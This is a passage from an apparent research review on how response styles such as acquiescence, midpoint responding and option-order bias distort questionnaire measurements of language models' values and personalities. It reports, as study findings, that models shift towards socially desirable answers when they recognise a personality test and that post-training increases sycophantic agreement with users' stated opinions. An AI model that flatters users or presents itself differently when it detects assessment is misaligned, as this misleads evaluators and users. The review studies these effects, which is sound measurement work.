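Yes–no questions are a simpler test because they have no midpoint and the researcher can reverse the question itself. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that models are biased towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Braun had expected them to say "yes" too often, as people do. The results for German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

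The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on legal texts. In the neutral form of each question, the model had to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other forms were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

The models rejected the first label more often in the plain yes–no question than in the neutral form, with increases ranging from 31% to 203% across models. This resembles the earlier finding that models endorse fewer value statements when they answer yes or no than when they give ratings. However, the neutral form always listed the same label first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the difference.

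The evidence that models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning is much weaker. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second label in the neutral form. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first label. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first label in the neutral form.

A fairer test combines the "agree" and "disagree" questions, just as balanced keying combines forward and reversed items. A model that follows the content would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so "yes" would make up 50% of its answers. The published counts for the 3,394 English questions give these results:

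| Model | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" | "Yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o leaned neither way. Misresponse could explain the surplus of "yes" answers from Llama 3.1 and Gemma, since they usually answered "yes" to the "agree" question and would do so again if they overlooked the "dis-" in "disagree". Mistral and Llama 3.3 mostly answered "no" to the "agree" question, so overlooking the prefix would have led them to answer "no" again. They instead answered "yes" to 78% and 92% of the "disagree" questions, so misresponse cannot explain their surplus.

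Some newer models do show a preference for "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tests whether 16 models consider an action wise, then repeats the question with three reversed wordings, such as whether the action is a mistake. Seven models took the same side under all three. Several of them said "yes" to only 19% to 36% of the questions about wisdom but to 75% to 90% of the reversed ones, as a consistently cautious respondent would. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched sides under all three wordings, so their apparent caution seems to have been a preference for the word "no". One reversed version of a question is therefore enough to raise doubts about an apparent disposition of the model.

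### How far do these results extend?

None of these studies tested reversed items about values. Meyer and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they covered only personality and risk. The domain seems to matter, because the average size of the bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality ones. They also note that they tested no base models and that their formula leaves out midpoint and extreme responding. They do not establish what causes the bias.

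Another limit they discuss is that some items may not apply to models. "I like to go to parties," for example, presupposes a body and a social life, so a model may have nothing to base its answer on except the format of the scale. If so, the contradictions would show that the questionnaire is unsuitable for models, and models might still differ in stable ways that a better instrument could detect.

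*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) looked for such differences with a much simpler task. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how pleasant, concrete or moral they are. The paper divides the variation in the ratings into four parts: variation shared by all models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The general tendency corresponds to the directional bias discussed here.

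Model-specific responses to particular words accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variation, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. These responses were also consistent across tasks, since a model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations. Models therefore differ in more than directional bias.

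Some of the 16.9% may still reflect scale use, because the method removes a lean that is the same for every word but does not remove compression toward the midpoint. A model that stays close to the midpoint rates good words lower and bad words higher than other models do, and the method counts these differences as the model's own view of each word. Ratings of morality, the quality closest to values, also contained a substantial general lean, so a value questionnaire for models would have to deal with the same bias.

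## What produces these styles in a model?

No single cause explains how language models use rating scales. Researchers have tested some possible causes by changing one thing and checking whether the answers change. They have only inferred others from patterns in the answers.

| Candidate cause | What researchers have changed | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most probable option | The method of turning probabilities into answers | Changes endpoint and midpoint shares directly |
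| Preference for labels or positions | The order and numbering of options | Format affects answers, but the roles of digit, word and position are mostly unclear |
| Post-training | The training data and method | Changes which opinions a model expresses; its effect on rating habits is inferred |
| Socially desirable answering | The number of items shown, and whether the prompt names the test | Context shifts answers in the desirable direction; the reason is inferred |
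| Weak handling of negation | The wording of items | Matters for some models, but explains little of the directional bias |

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows and makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that a scoring model scores highly.

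### Choosing the most probable option

Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35. Its apparent response style depends on how researchers turn these numbers into answers:

| Method | Answers | Mean | Endpoint share | Midpoint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable option (temperature 0) | Always 5 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability-weighted mean, rounded | Always 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
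| Random draws at temperature 0.5 | Mixed | 4.03 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Random draws at temperature 1 | Mixed | 3.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of 5 from 0.35 to 0.52. At temperature zero, the model always picks 5, its most likely answer, so it looks like an extreme responder. If its average answer is rounded to a whole number instead, it never uses the ends of the scale.

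Decoding, the step from probabilities to answers, cannot fully explain these styles. Meyer and colleagues found much the same dependence on item keying when they read the probabilities directly. Drawing answers at random from the probabilities also adds little variety if the model has put most of the probability on one option. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare scenarios ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the most common answer made up a median of 63% to 84% of a model's replies. The paper compares this with 20% for random choice on a five-point scale. The most common of ten random answers would make up about 38% on average, but the models' replies were still clearly more concentrated than that.

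### An early comparison of base and post-trained models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023; journal version 2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether changes in question wording and format that shift people's answers also shift models' answers. They made five such changes to questions from the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey. They also added misspellings and scrambled letters, which do not shift people's answers. Nine models answered every version 50 times at temperature 1. Six were the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes, so they can be compared directly before and after post-training.

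Three of the five tests are relevant to these styles. The figures are changes in percentage points. A positive figure means the change is in the same direction as in humans, and an asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

| Change | Llama 2 base (7B, 13B, 70B) | Llama 2 chat (7B, 13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest agreement ("Wouldn't you agree…?") | +2, −12, +7 | +1*, +2*, +11 |
| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | −60, −55, −42 | −7*, −7*, +4* |
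| Remove the middle option | +1*, −3, +12 | +20, +21, +26 |

No model followed the human pattern on all five tests, and every model reacted to misspellings. The chat models were generally less sensitive than the base models to changes in wording, but more sensitive to misspellings. Where misspellings affected both versions of a model, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

The test with "forbid" suggests that the base models tend to choose "A. Yes" regardless of the wording. A consistent respondent would choose "yes" to forbidding something as often as "no" to allowing it, but the base models chose "yes" to forbidding 42 to 60 points more often than "no" to allowing. A model that always chose "A. Yes" would score −100 on this test and zero on the agreement test, which compares how often it chooses A under both wordings. The base models' results partly resemble this pattern.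 They could have favoured the letter A, the word "yes" or the first position, since all three coincided. This reading is tentative because there were only 40 pairs of questions.

#### The odd/even scale test

The last row of the table comes from 126 questions that Tjuatja and colleagues asked with and without a middle option. When the middle option is missing, people tend to move to the moderate options beside it. The chat models made this shift much more than the base models did, which suggests that post-training had made them choose the middle option more often. However, the test measures the gain in moderate answers and doesn't directly measure the midpoint share. Misspellings moved the same measure by 8 to 16 points in the two smaller chat models, so part of their shift may be instability. In the largest chat model, misspellings moved it by at most about 7 points, far less than the 26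 points from removing the midpoint.

Rupprecht and colleagues later also found that post-trained models moved towards the centre when a five-point scale replaced a four-point one, which supports the midpoint result. Later evidence on acquiescence is mixed. Braun thought the 176 agreement questions were too few, so ran the larger yes–no study discussed earlier. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others, including models that reason before answering.

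### What post-training can change

Some preferences for labels probably come from the base model. In the number-picking experiment described earlier, 3 was the most common choice between 1 and 5 in most tests of base models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) shows how fine-tuning could strengthen such a preference. It compared models' one-word answers in 96 categories with the most common answers of 105 other models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of replies that matched the most common answer from 0.23 to 0.54, partly because the model learned to answer at all. The base model had already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not change this figure.

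Preference training can go further and change which answer is most probable. In the standard theory, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly that score changes the probabilities. Using the invented probabilities above, suppose training gives a reward of 1 to the answer 3, because it sounds balanced, and 0 to the rest. With β = 1, the probability of 3 rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of 5 falls from 0.35 to 0.26. With β = 3, the model answers 3 about 83% of the time. A modest reward for balance could therefore turn a model that leaned towards 5 into a midpoint responder.

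#### Evidence from training experiments

Experiments confirm that training can make a model more neutral, at least in the opinions it expresses. In *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38, mostly early in training. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Alpaca, produced a contrasting mix of stances on immigration. Later preference training on a common general-purpose dataset had little effect on the model's stances.

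Preference training has a large effect when the data consistently favour one side. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one pole of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training on everyday decisions with two possible answers. The models moved towards whichever pole the researchers chose, even when the base model had leaned the other way. The shift carried over to new topics and to free-text answers.

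Training on mixed opinions can also produce a one-sided model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the majority's answers than the training data did. This happened under all five combinations of training methods, although some amplified the imbalance less.

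All of these are true interventions, but they measured which opinion a model chose or expressed, not how often it used the midpoint or ends of a rating scale regardless of the item's content.

#### Does post-training always make models less like people?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on 25.9 million responses from psychological experiments. Post-trained models predicted people's responses less well in almost every comparison, though the differences were small on average (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models). The gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The models had not only become more certain of the same answers, because their most probable answers matched people's less often after post-training.

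How much damage training does depends on what it rewards. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model further trained on human responses, predicted people's responses better than it had before that training, even on new tasks. On questionnaires, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models tended to be better than base models at predicting a respondent's next answer from the previous ones. A model can become better at using information about a respondent while becoming less like people in other ways.

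#### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, high reasoning effort made the simulated employees more similar to people for three models and less similar for three others. The change in questionnaire scores was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated consumers' purchases, prompts to reason made the distribution of answers less like the human one. The paper suggests that written reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows the range of its answers.

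Reasoning had a more favourable effect in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where it brought the models' balance of opinions closer to that of the training data. They measured this balance by counting the questions a model answered like each group, so reasoning could improve the match and still make a model's answers to a single question less varied.

### Socially desirable answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues published early evidence on this cause in 2024, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new chat for each batch. When the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across five traits, GPT-4's scores shifted towards the desirable end by an average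 of 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Llama 3's shifted by 0.98 standard deviations, and those of all the other models tested moved in the same direction.

Salecha and colleagues argue that models give answers that make them look better when they can infer that someone is assessing their personality. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling a model that it was taking such a survey shifted its answer to a single item about as much as showing it five items at once, so prompt length cannot be the whole explanation. The shift also persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, so it did not depend on always choosing the most probable option.

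Negation may have affected the size of the shift. When every item was reverse-keyed, with negations in the wording, GPT-4's average shift fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points. If GPT-4 overlooked the negation in about a quarter of the items, those items would move the score in the wrong direction and produce this drop. The shift may also have shrunk because negated items sound less like the familiar questionnaire. The negation check by Meyer and colleagues, described earlier, makes negation an unlikely general cause of the directional bias.

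#### Do newer models do the same?

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a similar test, run in April 2025 on GPT-4o, o1 and their smaller versions. The models answered four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", either one item at a time or all items together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were healthier when the items appeared together. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 17.5 to 5.6. However, the same model reported more alcohol use when it saw all the alcohol items together.

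Midpoint responding could explain part of these results. A model that sees one item without the others may choose a middle answer, which on a list of symptoms indicates fairly serious illness. Average answers to single items on the anxiety and depression questionnaires were at or above the midpoint, and GPT-4's single-item scores in the earlier study were fairly close to 3. Adding items may therefore move a model away from a cautious middle answer as well as towards a desirable one. O'Malley notes that midpoint responding does not fit the alcohol results, where some models started near the bottom of the scale.

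The evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Changing the reasoning effort hardly altered the averages. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found large shifts towards desirable ratings in nine models when the instructions changed, and much smaller shifts when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements. Neither study repeated the test with different numbers of items.

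#### Does the desirable answer come from post-training?

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, suggest that instruction tuning leads models to give socially desirable ratings. They asked people and 11 models to rate invented cases, such as how likely a landlord would be to invite an applicant to view a flat. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. Instruction-tuned models still showed stereotypes on another test, so Weeber and colleagues attribute the favourable ratings to socially desirable answering rather than an absence of bias.

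The other models fit this explanation less well. Mistral 7B already favoured trans women by 0.17 points as a base model, and did so by 0.15 after instruction tuning. Base models also gave many unusable answers. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the cause and did not train any models to test it.

### Does a bias in both directions rule out post-training?

Meyer and colleagues argue that the directional bias in their 56 models does not seem to come from post-training. If it came from sycophancy, a tendency to please users by agreeing with them, the models should all lean towards agreement, but some lean towards disagreement. The bias does not seem to come from social desirability either. A model that presents itself as calm would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so their formula would count this pattern as a trait, not as bias.

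The argument about desirability is sound for a balanced questionnaire, but it does not show that models rarely give socially desirable answers. The analysis compares models with each other, so it would miss a shift that they all share. The main condition also presented each item in a separate chat, the setup in which Salecha and colleagues found the least bias toward such answers.

The argument about sycophancy is weaker. It rules out a common push towards agreement, but post-training differs between developers and could push their models in different directions. Dierking and colleagues showed that training can move a model's values either way. In the Lithuanian audit, the Claude and GPT-5 models leaned in opposite directions, which is consistent with differences in post-training. Differences in the base models could produce the same pattern, and Meyer and colleagues tested no base models.

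Agreeing with a user also differs from agreeing with a questionnaire item. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that three base models already agreed with a user's stated opinion about 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. After further training, they did so 82% to 92% of the time. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also found that post-training increased agreement with a stated opinion in four open training pipelines, while recent frontier models behaved differently, in ways that suggest a different training method. But a questionnaire item such as "I worry about things" is not the user's opinion, so sycophancy gives no particular reason to expect a model to agree with it.

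Researchers could test this directly, because the developers of OLMo and Tülu publish a version of the model after each training stage. They could give every version the same balanced questionnaire and calculate each version's directional bias. A bias already present in the base model would suggest that the training that produced that model was the source, while a bias that appeared or changed direction after a later stage would suggest that stage as the likely cause.

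## How do response styles distort comparisons of value scores between models?

Two models with the same values can get different value scores because they use the rating scale differently. A simple formula shows how:

**value score = midpoint + stretch × (value − midpoint) + shift**

The value is the score the model would get if it had no response style. Shift is the model's directional bias, the number of points it adds to every rating. Stretch is how widely the model spreads its ratings around the midpoint. A stretch of 1 leaves the ratings unchanged, one below 1 pulls them towards the midpoint (scale compression), and one above 1 pushes them towards the ends.

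Suppose two models with identical values complete the PVQ, which has a six-point scale centred on 3.5. Model A's ratings match its values. Model B's ratings are half as far from 3.5 (a stretch of 0.5), with 0.5 then added to each (a shift of +0.5).

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of both models | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Model A's scores | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
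| Model B's scores | 5.0 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Difference (B − A) | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1.25 |

B's score for power is 3.5 + 0.5 × (2 − 3.5) + 0.5 = 3.25, so B seems to value power much more than A does. The distortion is largest for power because both styles raise a low score, compression by 0.75 points and the shift by 0.5. On benevolence the two effects partly cancel, since compression lowers the score by 1 point and the shift raises it by 0.5.

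The formula is a simplification, because real response styles may not be linear. The scale ends at 6, so a shift of +1 would give both benevolence and universalism a 6 and hide the difference between them. Extreme responding can also reverse the order of two values. Suppose that, without a response style, a model would rate the three items for one value 4, 4 and 4, and those for another 6, 6 and 3, for averages of 4 and 5. If the model turned every rating above 3.5 into a 6 and every rating below it into a 1, the averages would become 6 and 4.33.

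### What centring and standardising remove

Centring subtracts each model's mean rating from its value scores. Standardising then divides the results by the model's standard deviation across values. In the example, model A has a mean of 4.125 and a standard deviation of 1.34, and model B has a mean of 4.3125 and a standard deviation of 0.67.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
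| Model A, centred | 1.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| Model B, centred | 0.69 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −1.06 |
| Either model, standardised | 1.03 | 0.65 | −0.09 | −1.59 |

Centring removes the shift, because a constant added to every rating raises the mean by the same amount. The differences between B's values remain half the size of A's, because centring doesn't undo the compression. The false gap in power shrinks only from 1.25 to 1.06, and the gap in benevolence grows from 0.5 to 0.69. Centring changes each gap by only 0.19 points, the difference between the two means. The means are this close because B's compression lowered its mean by 0.31 points, which offset more than half of the 0.5-point shift.

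Standardising also removes the stretch and makes the two profiles identical. The four values keep the same ranking at every stage, because adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number cannot change their order.

Each step also discards information if the difference it removes was real. Centring removes any real difference between models in the overall strength of their values. It also makes every score depend on the others. If a third model had the same scores as A except for a power score of 4, its mean would be higher, at 4.625, and its centred benevolence score would be 0.88 compared with A's 1.38, even though their raw benevolence scores are the same.

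Standardising removes real differences between models in how strongly they prefer some values to others, so a model with mild priorities looks the same as one with strong priorities in the same order. It also magnifies noise when a model rates everything nearly alike, and it cannot be done for a model that gives the same answer to every item. Ranking discards even more information, because it treats a gap of 0.1 points between two neighbouring values the same as a gap of 2 points.

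#### Can a general difference in level be real?

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad difference between models that may be partly substantive, rather than only a difference in response style. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component, which is a weighted combination of these scores, explained 47.1% of the variance between models.

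The component seems to reflect, in part, how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. Items that human raters judged to be about inner life correlated positively with it, and socially desirable items correlated negatively. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items. A score that gave most weight to those items correlated 0.86 with the component. But the six properties the raters judged, including inner life and desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component.

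This component raises the ratings of some items and lowers those of others, so it is not a pure shift. It still matters for centring, because many PVQ portraits describe what a person wants or enjoys. A model whose outputs don't claim wants or enjoyment may give low ratings to much of the questionnaire, and centring would then remove a real feature of its self-description.

### Why the PVQ cannot reveal a directional bias

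All PVQ items are forward-keyed, so every rating is the sum of the value and the shift. If a model without compression averages 4.5, its values could average 4.5 with no shift or 4.0 with a shift of +0.5. More forward-keyed items would not separate the value from the shift, because each rating would contain the same sum. Reverse-keyed items would separate them, but would not reveal compression, which has the same effect on both kinds of item as weaker values.

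Meyer and colleagues traced most of the systematic variation between models on a personality inventory to directional bias. Across their personality and risk instruments with enough items of both kinds, this bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. Two models can be biased in opposite directions, so the false gap between them can be larger than the bias of either. These figures cannot be converted into PVQ points, because the instruments used different scales and none of them measured values.

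### How published studies handle scale use

In an early study, Rozen and colleagues subtracted each conversation's mean rating from its value scores, then ranked the values and compared the ranking with people's. This correction is standard in value research, and researchers also apply it to human respondents. For example, *AI and My Values* (2026) subtracts each participant's mean over all 57 items. Centring does not affect the ranking, because it shifts all the value scores in a conversation by the same amount.

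Some later studies did not centre the ratings. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the PVQ ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o gave the highest average ratings in all four groups of values, and DeepSeek gave the lowest in most of them. A general tendency for some models to give higher ratings than others, regardless of an item's content, could produce this pattern on its own.

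Segerer's main conclusion is that DeepSeek gives less weight to power and achievement, in line with collectivist culture. The regression behind this estimates each model's overall level separately, so a constant shift in DeepSeek's ratings cannot explain the result, but a wider spread could. The regression also places these values lowest for the other two models, so a model with the same priorities that used more of the scale would rate them lower still. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10.

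Segerer acknowledges that the difference may also come from how each model understands a chatbot's role. In its explanations, DeepSeek wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied wanting to impress anyone, but it counted doing its job well as a kind of success and chose "a little like me".

#### Corrections that leave the stretch

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 models how similar various responses to everyday questions were to their own thoughts, then centred the scores to adjust for differences in scale use. Within a model family, the smaller models scored similarly across all values, while the larger ones showed clearer preferences. The smaller models may have had weaker preferences, or may have used a narrower range of the scale. Centring cannot separate these explanations, and standardising would have hidden the difference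 between smaller and larger models whatever its cause.

Another approach is to subtract the mean rating of all other portraits from the mean rating of the portraits for the value of interest. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) uses this difference to measure how well a prompt gives a model a particular value. For benevolence in the example above, the difference is 1.83 for model A and 0.92 for model B. The subtraction removes the shift, but model B would seem only half as responsive to the prompt because it compresses the scale.

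Many studies also average over several prompts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses three templates and has models answer in words instead of digits. Han and colleagues used six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse. Averaging over both orders can cancel a preference for early or late options, but not a tendency to claim to be like everyone, because that tendency depends on what the options mean, not on their order.

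#### Comparisons that ignore both styles

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 40-item PVQ, centred the scores and correlated the models' profiles. Nearly all pairs correlated above 0.85. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correlations with the other models averaged 0.70.

Pearson's correlation, the measure they used, is unaffected by shift or stretch, so models A and B would correlate perfectly with or without centring. The high correlations therefore show that the models order and space their values similarly, but not that they hold those values equally strongly.

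#### Ranking models instead of values

Ranking values within one model is much safer than ranking models on one value. In the example, benevolence ranks first and power last for both models, despite their different response styles. But B ranks above A on power only because of its response style.

A ranking of models can also be stable for the wrong reason. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two reasonable actions in everyday scenarios. Each model's score on a value dimension was the share of its choices that favoured one side. The ranking largely held across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even though the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

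However, the options always appeared in the same order. An automatic check could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 items, and in 129 of those it was the second. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore get a high score under every condition. This is the forced-choice equivalent of a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effects, but Didenko and colleagues note that its records lack the details needed to judge whether it could have detected small ones.

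They reviewed 14 earlier instruments for measuring models' values and found that only three reported statistics on reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. The study discussed next is one of the three.

### Is the difference between models larger than the noise?

Even without a response style, two models' scores may differ only because their answers vary from run to run or from prompt to prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with 12 models and ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two international surveys. The topics included happiness, religion and abortion. For each model and question, they calculated a ratio:

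**noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models**

Each spread is a standard deviation. The first is across ten runs of the same prompt. The second is across 30 prompts, each pairing a neutral, friendly or combative tone with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being. The third is across the 12 models' mean answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

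Refusals left 117 usable pairs of model and question. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Model size alone does not predict reliability, since GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o-mini. The figures for the proprietary models may be too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad could not fully measure how much those models' answers varied between runs.

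The tone of the prompt also changed where models appeared on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries along two value dimensions. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, a distance comparable to those between countries and larger than the 1.69 units between Mistral 7B and GPT-4o with the neutral tone. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

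The threshold of 1 is strict. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined effect if they are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, so some of the 49 pairs would pass with a different formula. The ratio also applies to giving the questionnaire once, and a researcher who averages over many prompts can estimate a model's mean answer much more precisely.

Averaging does not remove a response style, and the ratio can make the style look like signal. If models have different but stable shifts, their mean answers lie further apart, which increases the denominator and lowers the ratio. A model that answers 3 to everything has no noise. For this reason, Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a test of reliability, not of whether the answers measure culture.

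A model can be unstable on a question even when the overall result is good. On the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating, 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to its first prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29 prompts.

### Do questionnaire profiles match what models write?

Correcting scores for scale use makes questionnaire profiles easier to compare, but they may still be weak evidence of how models behave. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the PVQ profiles of eight open-weight models with the responses the models were likely to generate.

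Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would generate certain ready-made responses, rather than analysing text it wrote freely. The responses came from the Value Portrait dataset, which they used for 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five responses. Han and colleagues had linked these responses to values by testing whether people who scored high on a value also found a response similar to their own thoughts. A model scored high on a value if it gave high probabilities to the responses linked to that value.

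The rankings of values from the 40-item and 21-item PVQ had an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from response probabilities correlated only 0.31 with those from the 40-item version and 0.28 with those from the 21-item version. For the 40-item version, the correlation ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the response probabilities than on the questionnaire.

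A constant shift or stretch cannot explain this mismatch, because neither changes a ranking. Centring or standardising the PVQ scores would leave the correlations unchanged.

The probability scores also have weaknesses. A long response is less probable than a short one, so values linked to long responses tend to score lower. The mismatch remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length. But the responses linked to different values come from different requests, and the method does not adjust for how predictable the responses to each request are. This could explain some of the consistent changes in power and hedonism.

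The scores may also contain little information about values. The probabilities of responses linked to the same value were no more alike than those of randomly grouped responses, so the low correlations could partly reflect noise. The dataset does contain some information about values, because ratings from people whose answers had not been used to link responses to values showed some grouping by value.

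#### Do models recognise what the questionnaire measures?

Song and colleagues suggest that models give consistent answers on the PVQ partly because they can tell which value an item measures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.69 at recognising the values behind the 40 PVQ items, but only 0.09 at recognising the values and traits linked to the ready-made responses.

To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the PVQ items to make the values less obvious. The share of the variation in ratings that depended on which value an item measured fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change could be due to chance. In four pairs of models, instruction tuning raised this share from 42% to 61% on the original items but made no difference on the rewritten ones, which is further evidence for the explanation.

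#### Evidence from choices and free text

Other measures of behaviour also agree only weakly with the PVQ. Huang and colleagues wrote scenarios based on 3,000 Reddit posts and had models choose between actions that represented different values. The models' PVQ profiles correlated 0.32 with these choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so a weak link between stated values and choices is not unique to models.

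*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) examined freely written answers from 35 configurations of open-weight models, tested on more than 5,000 situations. Another model identified the values in the text. In the 14 configurations where a comparison was possible, the ranking of values from the PVQ was almost unrelated to the ranking from the text, with a correlation of 0.04. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it found no values in nearly half of the answers.

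Ratings predicted behaviour better when both concerned the same situations. Models rated each possible response on its own and later chose between pairs of responses, shown in both orders. In the median configuration, the model chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half a match. The link between ratings and choices met the study's standards for reliability in ten of the 17 configurations with usable data. Even this measure depends somewhat on scale use, because a model that keeps its ratings within a narrow range produces more ties, which move its result towards 50%.

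## How do response styles distort comparisons with human norms?

A model that gives the neutral answer to every question can look closer to people than one that shares the majority's opinion. This happens because common alignment scores reward answers near the middle of the human distribution. One such score, for a single person and question, is

**alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options**

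Researchers then average it over people and questions. Suppose a five-point item where 10% of people answer 1 (strongly disagree), 20% answer 2, 30% answer 3, 25% answer 4 and 15% answer 5 (strongly agree).

| Model's answers | Average distance from people | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2.15 | 0.57 |
| Always 2 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Always 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Always 4 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
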